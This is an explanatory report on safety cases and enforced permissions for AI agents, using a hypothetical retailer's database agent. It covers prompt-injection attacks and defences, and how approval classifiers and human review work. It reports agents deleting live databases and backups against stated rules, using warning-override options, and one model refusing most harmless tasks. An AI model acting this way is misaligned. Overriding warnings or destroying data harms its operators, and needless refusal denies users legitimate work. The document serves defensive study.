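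Following AMLAS in full is a lot of work. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for an emergency braking component that detects pedestrians, the process yields 34 pieces of safety evidence. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models, especially classifiers, that learn from a fixed set of examples before going into use. A retailer that rents a language model can't inspect its training data or control how the supplier trained it. The retailer can still use AMLAS's stages on requirements, verification and deployment, but will need other arguments where the supplier provides no evidence.

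No method can prove that a list of hazards is complete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends continuous review by suitable people, during design and at fixed points after deployment, and notes that simulations may reveal unexpected hazards. Part of the retailer's claim therefore always depends on who looked for hazards and how thoroughly.

### Dividing the claim into layers

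Once the retailer knows its hazards, it can divide the top claim among its safeguards. If it relied on only one, it would have no protection when that one failed. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) contends that no single layer of enforcement can make an agent safe, however well built, because nobody can list every possible failure in advance. It cites a benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety. Newer models may do better, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact score.

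For an agent like the retailer's, the claim divides naturally into five layers. Each needs its own evidence and has its own defeaters.

| Layer | Claim | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The agent can delete records only with a reviewer's approval. | An old password in a settings file lets the agent delete records directly. |
| Containment | The agent's actions can't reach the backups. | The agent's database credential also works on the backup storage. |
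| Recovery | The retailer can restore deleted records. | The backups leave out a table that someone added last month. |
| Behaviour | The agent proposes a destructive action at most once in 10,000 actions. | The test data were tidier than the live database. |
| Monitoring | Staff find out about a loss while a good copy still exists. | The alarm counts records, but the agent has blanked them without deleting them. |

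The retailer can now estimate whether its safeguards are sufficient. A destructive action here is one that would remove valid records. The 11% figure below comes from published test results, which belong with the other evidence on approval. The remaining figures are invented.

1. The agent takes 2,000 actions a week for 13 weeks, which is 26,000 actions.
2. It proposes one destructive action per 10,000, so the retailer should expect 2.6 of them.
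3. The reviewer misses 11%, so an average of 0.286 destructive actions go ahead.
4. Recovery fails once in 1,000 attempts, so the expected number of unrecoverable losses is 0.000286.

If N is the number of actions, p the rate of destructive proposals, m the share of those proposals that the reviewer misses and r the share of recoveries that fail, the expected number of unrecoverable losses is N × p × m × r. When this number is very small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one loss. The retailer's risk is therefore about 2.9 in 10,000, which is nearly three times the limit, so the claim is false.

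Improving any one of the three safeguards would be enough. The retailer could reduce failed recoveries to 1 in 3,000, find a reviewer that misses fewer than 4% of destructive actions, or reduce the agent's destructive proposals to 1 in 29,000. Recovery is probably the best place to start, because the retailer can automatically rehearse restoring records thousands of times without waiting for the agent to make a mistake.

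The retailer could also make the claim true by shortening the period it covers, without making anything safer. Over four weeks the agent takes 8,000 actions, and the same calculation gives a risk of about 0.9 in 10,000, below the limit. Reviewers of a safety case should therefore ask why it uses the period it does, and what the risk would be over a year.

The formula holds only if containment and monitoring work, though neither appears in it. If the agent finds a way to delete records without going through the reviewer, the 11% no longer applies and all 2.6 destructive actions go ahead, which raises the risk to about 26 in 10,000. If the retailer keeps backups for 30 days but takes 40 days to notice that a record is missing, the recovery will fail however well it worked in rehearsals.

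### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the failure rates assumes that the safeguards fail independently. This assumption is often wrong, and errors in it can matter more than errors in the rates.

Suppose the agent's credential can delete the backups as well as the live records. In the worst case, every destructive action that gets past the reviewer removes both. The recovery factor then drops out of the calculation, and the expected number of unrecoverable losses rises from 0.000286 to 0.286. If the losses occur independently, the chance of at least one in the 13 weeks is about one in four, roughly 2,500 times the limit. The recovery tests may all have been accurate, but they measured only how often a restore works when the backup exists.

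Even a much weaker connection ruins the result. If only one in 100 of these destructive actions also removes the backups, recovery fails about 1.1% of the time instead of 0.1%. The risk is then about 31 in 10,000.

The agent and the reviewer can also share a mistake. Suppose a database note wrongly labels a group of accounts as obsolete. The agent proposes to delete them, and the reviewer reads the same note and approves. If one in ten destructive proposals arises this way, and the reviewer misses all of those and still misses 11% of the others, it misses about 20% overall. That raises the risk to about 5.2 in 10,000. An average miss rate from a test with few misleading notes would not reveal the problem.

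Barrett and colleagues identified the same weakness in RobotCorp's checks. Their case assumes that the automated tools are diverse because the company chose them to be, but if they all miss the same faults, they catch no more than one tool would. The problem gets worse if the coding agent helps to write the tools, since they may then miss the same faults as the agent. The case therefore requires a record of who wrote each tool, and only tools that the agent didn't work on count towards diversity. The case also doesn't accept the agent's descriptions of its code as evidence unless something else confirms them.

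SACE expects engineers to look for common causes of failure throughout a project. For each pair of safeguards, the retailer could ask what would defeat both. Likely answers include a shared credential, a shared supplier, the same misleading data, and the same model acting as agent and reviewer. Some of these are easy to fix. For example, keeping the backups in a separate account that the agent cannot use would let the retailer put the recovery factor back into its calculation.

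### Which evidence suits which claim?

The five layers need different kinds of evidence. Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families:

- empirical results, such as tests
- mechanistic evidence about how the system works inside
- comparisons with another system
- expert judgement
- formal methods, which use mathematics or logic to check a design
- data from operation
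- evidence from models of the system.

They sort claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based types, and allow for overlap between categories.

The retailer's claim that the agent can't reach the backups is a constraint. The retailer can support it by inspecting the access rules, checking them with formal methods and trying the forbidden action. The claim about how often the agent proposes destructive actions needs test results and operating data, because nobody can work out the rate by reading the model's code. The most convincing evidence for recovery would be a record of complete restores.

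Formal evidence has limits too. Doshi and colleagues wrote a logical model of their calendar agent and used software to search it for privacy leaks. The software quickly found leaks when the model had no safety rules, and found none once they added rules. However, it searched only sequences up to a limited length, and the model relied on private data being labelled correctly. If someone had labelled a medical appointment as public, the real agent could still have disclosed it.

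Lee and colleagues also separate five types of argument: demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based and normative. The retailer might make a comparative argument that the agent loses fewer records than the staff who did the job before. This is useful where no standard exists, but they note that developers often compare an AI system with people or software that nobody certified. An agent could lose fewer records than careless staff and still miss the 1 in 10,000 target.

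### Do frontier AI safety cases ignore established practice?

Safety engineers disagree with some AI researchers about what a safety case is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have departed from the practice that gave the method its reputation. In established industries, work on the case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of use, whereas frontier AI cases mostly try to show that a finished model is safe to release. The paper draws a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not simply because they didn't crash in tests.

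Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis weak. Many frontier AI cases consider only catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the harm reaches that level. They also criticise a case that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient.

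The RobotCorp trial supports part of this criticism. Barrett and colleagues were surprised that Google DeepMind treated stealth and situational awareness as necessary for a model to cause harm by scheming, without first listing the ways harm could occur. They had to add that analysis to the argument themselves.

Lee and colleagues argue that the older methods can't transfer unchanged. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Many tasks have no agreed correct answer to test against, and the model may change after the case is complete. Feakins and colleagues accept some of this. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to be hard to apply to systems this uncertain, and they praise the rigour of the tests in frontier AI cases.

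These difficulties excuse uncertainty about how a model will behave more than they excuse a poor analysis of what it could damage. The retailer may not know how often its agent will try to delete the wrong record, but it can easily foresee that the agent might. It can also make the early design decisions that Feakins and colleagues want, such as putting the backups under a separate account before connecting the agent.

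### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

An older objection, which applies in every industry, is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to collect favourable evidence. Haddon-Cave criticised this tendency after the Nimrod crash, and he was even harsher about the aircraft's own safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes him calling it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and saying that it missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise.

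Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook* and probably the best-known critic of safety cases, has identified confirmation bias as one of their main problems. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the danger of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it so. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research indicating that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

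Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some of the criticism rests on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. They find the concern about confirmation bias credible, but say it could be raised about any safety activity. Habli and other researchers also criticise frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on finished models, so an objection that he and his colleagues rejected for older industries may be fair for AI.

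In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, another specialist defends the people who assess safety cases. The writer had seen no systematic bias among them, and knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators that require safety cases. This is one person's experience, and it concerns independent assessors more than the people who write the cases. An AI developer that writes and approves its own case lacks the protection of independent assessment.

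Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases, which he thinks harm people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues respond that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This reasonably describes good practice, but it doesn't show that companies under commercial pressure will follow it.

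Searching for defeaters is a partial remedy. In the RobotCorp trial, the search led the team to abandon its original plan, withdraw a warrant and postpone the deployment decision. Those choices were easy because the company was imaginary and the researchers had no product to sell. A real retailer could assign the search to someone who gains nothing from the agent's release, and let that person try to delete a test backup with the agent's credential. If the attempt succeeds, the retailer can't rely on the estimate of 2.9 in 10,000, no matter how many restores it has rehearsed.

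## How are an agent's permissions set and enforced?

The retailer's safety case relies on the claim that its agent can delete records only with a reviewer's approval. The retailer could write this rule into the agent's prompt, but there it would only be a request to the model. The rule becomes a permission when software outside the model, such as the harness or the database, enforces it.

### Why a rule in a prompt is only a request

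An instruction never to delete records makes the model less likely to request a deletion. If the model requests one anyway, the instruction does not stop the harness from carrying it out.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, measured how much such instructions help against prompt injection. They hid malicious instructions in the files and command output that agents read while working. On especially vulnerable tasks, 58.2% of the attacks succeeded. Telling the agents to follow only the user's task, and repeating this after every command, cut the success rate to 14.3%.

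Instructions can fail without an attacker too. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by a company founder who posts as lifeof_jer, describes a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in a single call, which took nine seconds. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is one founder's account, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, but the agent evidently broke rules it could state.

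Warnings from other software are no more reliable. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) points out that some database tools print the name of the option that overrides a warning, and that agents trying to finish a task then use it. In one case Madden cites, a request to change a single field ended with the loss of 87 tables.

The retailer needs to enforce real permissions in both the harness and the database. The harness has information about the task, so it can apply detailed rules, such as allowing changes only to the two records in an open ticket. However, it can check only the requests that pass through it, and an agent with a command line and a database password can connect to the database directly. Prisma makes database tools and promotes its newest version as safe for agents, but Madden, who works there, acknowledges that no tool can stop a program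 that has the password from doing this. The database can apply its own rules to every connection, but these usually concern logins, tables and columns, not the task.

### What happens to one tool call

Suppose the agent finds two records for one customer and asks to delete the spare, record 4471. A well-designed system would handle the request in five steps:

1. Identity: the harness adds the agent's identity, the employee it is working for and the task number. The model doesn't supply these, because an attacker who could influence its text could then make it pose as an administrator.
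2. Credential: a separate service issues a credential for this task, which might work for 15 minutes and only on the customer table. The credential never appears in the model's prompt, so the model can't reveal it.
3. Policy check: software compares the whole request with the rules. It is not enough that the agent may request deletions. Record 4471 must also belong to the open task, and a reviewer must have approved its deletion.
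4. Execution: a program that the model can't alter sends the command to the database, which makes its own check of the credential.
5. Log entry: the system records the request, the rule that allowed or blocked it, and the result, in a log that the agent can't edit. Blocked requests belong in the log too, since a run of them may be the first sign of an attack.

It would be dangerous if a request could change between approval and execution. If someone approves the deletion of record 4471 and the agent then changes the number to 4472, the approval should no longer count. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) uses a secret key to compute a short code from the complete request, including the caller, the action and its arguments, and the approval is valid only for that code. The executing program, which alone can reach the outside service, computes the code again before acting. It refuses the request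 if the code has changed, or if the approval has expired or already been used.

On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Ma and Schmid's system reduced the success rate of attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%.

### Least privilege

Giving an agent only the access its current task needs limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks, because the agent can't misuse access it doesn't have.

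Permissions usually start with an allowlist, which names the permitted actions and blocks everything else. The alternative is to list forbidden actions, but then whoever writes the list has to think of every dangerous one. For example, a rule against the database commands "drop" and "truncate" doesn't stop an agent from overwriting every customer's name with a blank.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief, or an agent that has moved on to another task, can misuse them. A password in an old settings file may work for years, so a credential that expires after 15 minutes is much safer. But it gives little protection against mistakes made before it expires, such as the deletion of the founder's database, which took the agent only nine seconds.

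Limits on spending and on the rate of actions cap the total damage. They need to cover individual transactions, daily totals and the combined total across agents. If a company caps each refund at £100 but sets no daily total, its agent can issue 50 refunds of £99 and lose £4,950. Ten agents with daily limits of £500 each can lose £5,000 between them unless they share one limit. The best place to enforce a spending limit is at the payment service or bank, where a fault in the harness can't remove it.

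Least privilege also applies to what an agent can read. In Ma and Schmid's system, an agent can forward an invoice without seeing the whole document. The model gets a reference number and a short summary, and the executing program fetches the invoice only after checking the request. In separate tests for private data leaks, the system reduced the share of cases with a leak from 94.0% to 3.2%.

### Delegation

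An agent usually acts for someone and may have broader access than that person. For example, a call-centre employee may be allowed to view customer records but not delete them. If the agent uses its own login to delete a record at the employee's request, the employee has bypassed that restriction. Security engineers call a program that can be misused in this way a confused deputy.

The remedy is to check rights at every step in the chain. The agent should be able to take an action only if the user and the agent are both permitted to take it and the task requires it. When the agent passes part of the work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should have a subset of the agent's rights for that task. For example, a sub-agent that only looks for duplicates needs to read records but not change them.

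OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may view your calendar, already lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password. An extension lets a program exchange its credential for a narrower one that names both the user and the program acting for them. The retailer could use this to give each sub-agent its own credential. If a sub-agent then changed the wrong record, the retailer could tell from the log which employee, agent and sub-agent were involved.

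### The July 2026 database loss

On 28 July 2026, a Claude Opus 5 coding agent reportedly wiped the live database of a developer's personal website. All the accounts seem to derive from the developer's Reddit post. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer had given the agent access to the live database, and the agent was repairing the database's structure at the time.

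The most detailed report is Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), whose title quotes the agent's message to the developer. The agent ran prisma migrate diff, a command that helps plan database changes. The command can use a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes and then rebuilds from a project's saved history. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, so the command emptied all 22 tables. It then rebuilt the database from an out-of-date history, and two tables disappeared altogether. The website lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with its users, reviews and other data. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from backups.

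The command gave no warning. Madden explains that wiping the shadow database without confirmation is normal, since it is supposed to contain nothing of value. According to the documentation, users should not enter the same address for both databases, but the software did not enforce this.

Some common permissions would probably not have stopped this command. A rule that blocked commands containing "reset" or "drop" would have allowed it, and a person asked to approve it might have assumed from the word "diff" that it was a harmless comparison. A rule that restricted the command's arguments to addresses from a list of disposable databases would have worked.

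The simplest remedy was to give the agent a read-only login to the live database. The database would then have rejected any command to delete the tables. Antipov recommends read-only access by default, a separate test database, and confirmation before any change to a database's structure. The agent could have made its repairs on the test copy, and the developer or a separate program could have checked them and applied them to the live database. Madden describes a planned Prisma service of this kind, in which the agent requests a change but never holds a password that would let it make the change itself.

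### Permissions for the retailer's agent

The table below applies these principles to the retailer's customer database. The limits are invented, and allow for about 2,000 actions a week.

| Action | What the agent may do | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | Read records in the open task, without payment details | 1,000 a day | Harness, and a login that can't read payment details |
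| Correct an address | Change the address fields of one record at a time, and never to a blank | 300 a day | Harness, and a login that can change only these fields and an account's status |
| Close an account | Mark it as closed, quoting the customer's request | 50 a day | Harness |
| Merge or delete records | Propose the change. A merge needs matching names and dates of birth. | 20 a day in total | A separate program, which acts only after a reviewer approves |
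| Email a customer | Send a fixed confirmation to the email address held before the change | One per change | Email service |
| Change or remove a table | Nothing | None allowed | Database |
| Use the backups | Nothing | None allowed | A separate account |
| Change permissions or logs | Nothing | None allowed | Separate accounts |

With these limits, the safety case can include a maximum number of deletions that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. If the reviewer approved every bad proposal, the agent could get at most 20 records deleted a day. If staff took three days to notice, the retailer would have to restore at most 60.

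To check that the table is accurate, the retailer should attempt every forbidden action with the agent's real credential. It should also search for other credentials the agent can reach, since one forgotten password would make most of the table irrelevant.

### Programmable policies: Progent and AgentSpec

A fixed table of permissions suits an agent that does the same work every day. But a general assistant may need access to email for one task and a bank account for the next, and its user won't want to write new rules each time.

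*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write an agent's permissions. The model reads the user's request and writes rules for which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against these rules and blocks any call they don't allow. An organisation can add permanent rules that the model's rules can't override.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. At first, the policy permits only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy has to expand to cover reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the policy can shrink to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the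 inbox to an outside address. Following it would require expanding the policy again.

Progent applies a new policy automatically only if it allows no new tool calls. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ must satisfy A(P′) ⊆ A(P). A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be met, checks this. Any expansion needs approval. An attacker who fools the model that writes the rules can therefore make it propose permission to send email, but can't add that permission without approval.

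With GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another set of attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. These results assume a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, and no attacks succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. Many of the attacks that succeeded on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

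*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on correct policies, which people find hard to write, and for ignoring attacks that change only what the agent tells its user. It also warns that malicious text could loosen the policy during an update. The solver largely addresses this risk, but only if whoever approves policy expansions is paying attention.

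*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, a rule can require the agent to ask the user first. Other responses stop the agent, make it reconsider or substitute another action.

In tests, AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe code runs. It also prevented every hazardous action by a household robot, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The checks took milliseconds. However, Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote the rules for code runs from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the results are stronger evidence that AgentSpec can express rules against known dangers than that it will catch new ones.

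A language model, OpenAI's o1, also wrote rules after seeing 10% of the cases. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some failed because they protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, including one that banned a robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Progent and AgentSpec check an action after the model has chosen it. Another approach has the model choose the actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025.

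CaMeL uses two models. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A second model, which has no tools, processes emails, web pages and other untrusted text. The program stores this model's output, such as a date or a summary, without passing it to the planning model. The software that runs the program also tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a tool call that would send private data to the wrong person.

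If the retailer's agent worked this way, its program might read a ticket, have the second model extract two record numbers, and propose a merge. The ticket might contain an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, but the program has no step that sends email, and the instruction can't add one. The instruction could still make the second model extract the wrong record numbers. To catch that, the retailer would need another rule, such as requiring both records to belong to the customer who opened the ticket.

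CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each of which used CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague called Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the data, which contained a hidden instruction to email it to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the entire request as trusted. The messaging agent therefore sent the email as well as the Slack message. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy has this weakness if even one of its tools returns untrusted text.

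One remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, and to block any instruction that contains tool output. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, averaged across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the remedy added. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the remedy lowered it by another 3.2.

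### Later tests

Other researchers have since tested CaMeL and Progent under different conditions. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information, and they wrote 60 tasks that all do. The new tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a notice on a web page to log in before paying. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tests CaMeL on new attacks. Nguyen and colleagues adapted both methods to agents that type free-form commands into a command line.

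Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of tasks completed.

| Test | No added defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: open-ended tasks, GPT-4o | 37.8% / 53.3% | 1.7% / 6.7% | 0% / 0% |
| *The Devil is in the Context*: new attacks | 17.5% / not given | Not tested | 2.5% / 27.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: command line, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% / 54.0% | 43.0% / 17.0% | 43.0% / 31.5% |

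In Li and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks with any of the four main models because it couldn't revise its program. Progent can change its policy, but it often assigned the wrong permissions when there were many tools, and the errors accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful.

The defences did worse on the command line, where they prevented agents from completing many tasks and gave no measurable protection. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack success rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1% under Progent. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they tested their own adaptations of the defences, and imitated only CaMeL's main principle. One likely reason for the poor results is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything. Checking the recipient in a payment tool is easy, but working out everything a line of code will do is much harder. An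 operator who wants enforceable permissions should therefore give the agent narrow tools where possible, and rely mainly on isolation where the agent needs a command line.

### Harm from permitted actions

Even perfect enforcement can't stop an agent from doing serious harm with actions that are each permitted. Suppose the retailer's agent reads a misaligned spreadsheet and replaces 300 customers' addresses with their neighbours'. Every change affects a permitted field, contains a plausible address and stays within the daily limit. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that their own system doesn't guarantee that a permitted action is what the user intended. The calendar agent that told a user's colleagues about a medical appointment had also used only permitted tools.

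Actions that are routine separately can be harmful in combination. For example, if a retailer's agent changes the email address on a customer's account and then sends a password reset, it may give the account to a thief. The retailer could require a delay between the two actions, but only if someone has anticipated the combination. An agent with 20 tools has 400 possible sequences of two calls and 8,000 of three, before counting different arguments. Tracking data, as CaMeL does, can guard against one important group of these sequences, in which an agent reads private information and then sends it to an outsider.

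Permissions are therefore better evidence of the most damage an agent could do than of whether it will act correctly. The retailer still needs to test the agent's behaviour and have a way to undo 300 wrong address changes.

### Do narrow permissions make agents useless?

One objection to narrow permissions is that they stop agents from adapting to what they find, when that ability is the reason people use agents. The open-ended tests support this objection, since an agent that completes 0% of its tasks is useless even if it is secure.

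However, those tests were unusually hard on the defences. Every task required the agent to change its plan, whereas correcting addresses rarely does. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. In practice, an agent that lacks a permission can ask for it, which is the most natural response. At the rate Shi and colleagues measured, an agent whose policy changed 100 times a day would need about six approvals a day. In Ma and Schmid's system, a refusal can also come with a safe alternative, such as saving a draft.

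CaMeL seems to lower completion rates less as models improve. For the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it reduced the completion rate on the industrial tasks by 13.4 points, compared with the average of 21.6. The loss is still substantial, but better models can write plans that allow for more possibilities.

Better models might also need less protection. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. They warn that this may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, and that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in other tests. A cautious model can also be unhelpful. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. Resistance to attackers also would not have saved the developer's database in July, because no attacker was involved.

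The retailer can set stricter controls on some actions than on others. Shi and colleagues did this when they set up Progent for AgentDojo. They let agents use every tool that only read non-sensitive information, and used the model-written policy to control the rest. For actions that are easy to reverse, the retailer might accept a weaker defence that lets the agent complete more tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, a filter called PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove suspicious instructions, let 7.5% of attacks through but kept the completion rate at 90%. That could be acceptable for drafting replies to customers, but not for deleting their records.

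## Does approval by a person or a second model catch dangerous actions?

Permissions can't settle every case in advance. Deleting record 4471 is right if it duplicates another record but harmful if it belongs to a different customer, so the retailer's agent may only propose the deletion. The proposal then waits at an approval gate until a person or a second model allows it. The retailer's safety case assumed that the reviewer would miss 11% of destructive proposals, but that was the rate for a model in a test where people missed 86%.

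### How a gate sorts actions

Most gates review only some of an agent's actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software first refuses dangerous actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. An action's category depends on whether it can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. At the retailer, the agent can read a record immediately, needs a person's approval to merge two records, and is not allowed to remove a table.

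According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return an action to a person, who may change its details before it runs. The person could then correct the address in a merge that pairs the right two records but keeps the wrong address.

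### Why people stop reading the prompts

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve every file change and shell command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August they were accepting 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

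A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were harmful. The number of users who avoid the prompts is more worrying. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval.

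*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found that users had let actions run without approval prompts in 80 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

Reviewers pay less attention as approval requests accumulate, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each unnecessary request leaves reviewers with less attention for dangerous ones. A reviewer who gets five requests a day can read them all carefully, but by the 300th routine request most people click without reading carefully. Sending more actions to a person for approval can therefore make an agent less safe.

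### How many dangerous actions do people catch?

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to measure how often people refuse dangerous commands. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

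The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. The drop over a session may have occurred because people became tired, or because those who reached 50 prompts were the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier would have blocked in this study. It also sells the product it was measuring, and published the results when it announced that the classifier would become the default.

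By Anthropic's counts, the testers would have added very little to the classifier. They refused only six of the 116 commands that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands may be hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

People did better in two smaller studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. The prompts were in plain language, and some of the extra actions were fairly welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group allowed.

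Another group wrote standing rules before the day began, and blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. They chose "ask me" for most of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that builds up over several steps. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so an approval prompt that shows only the last step can't reveal that the file contains the full invoice rows.

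In one experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. When the screen showed the user's original restriction, the exact action and the combined effect of the earlier steps, they approved 24.2%. A plain log of the same facts lowered the figure to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the information. With 20 people in each group, the difference between the log and the fuller display could be chance. The fuller display doubled the median decision time to 33 seconds and raised refusals of legitimate requests from 8.3% to 14.2%.

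Half of the requests in that study were unsafe, which would keep almost any reviewer alert. If the retailer's agent proposed its full allowance of 20 merges and deletions a day, its reviewer would see about 1,800 proposals in 13 weeks, of which fewer than three would be destructive.

### How Anthropic's automatic reviewer works

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. It became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it later became the default on every plan.

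Many actions never reach the classifier. Tools that only read or search files run immediately, as do actions covered by a user's own narrow rules. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, on the assumption that developers can inspect and reverse them later. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands and web requests.

As Anthropic explains, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Without the explanations, the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. Leaving out the results also keeps out instructions that an attacker could have hidden in web pages or files. But the classifier may lack the information to determine what an action affects. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent asks to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whose job that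 is.

The classifier works in two stages:

1. A quick check answers yes or no without reasoning, and leans towards blocking.
2. If the quick check flags an action, the model reasons about it before making a final decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. If no user is present, the process stops.

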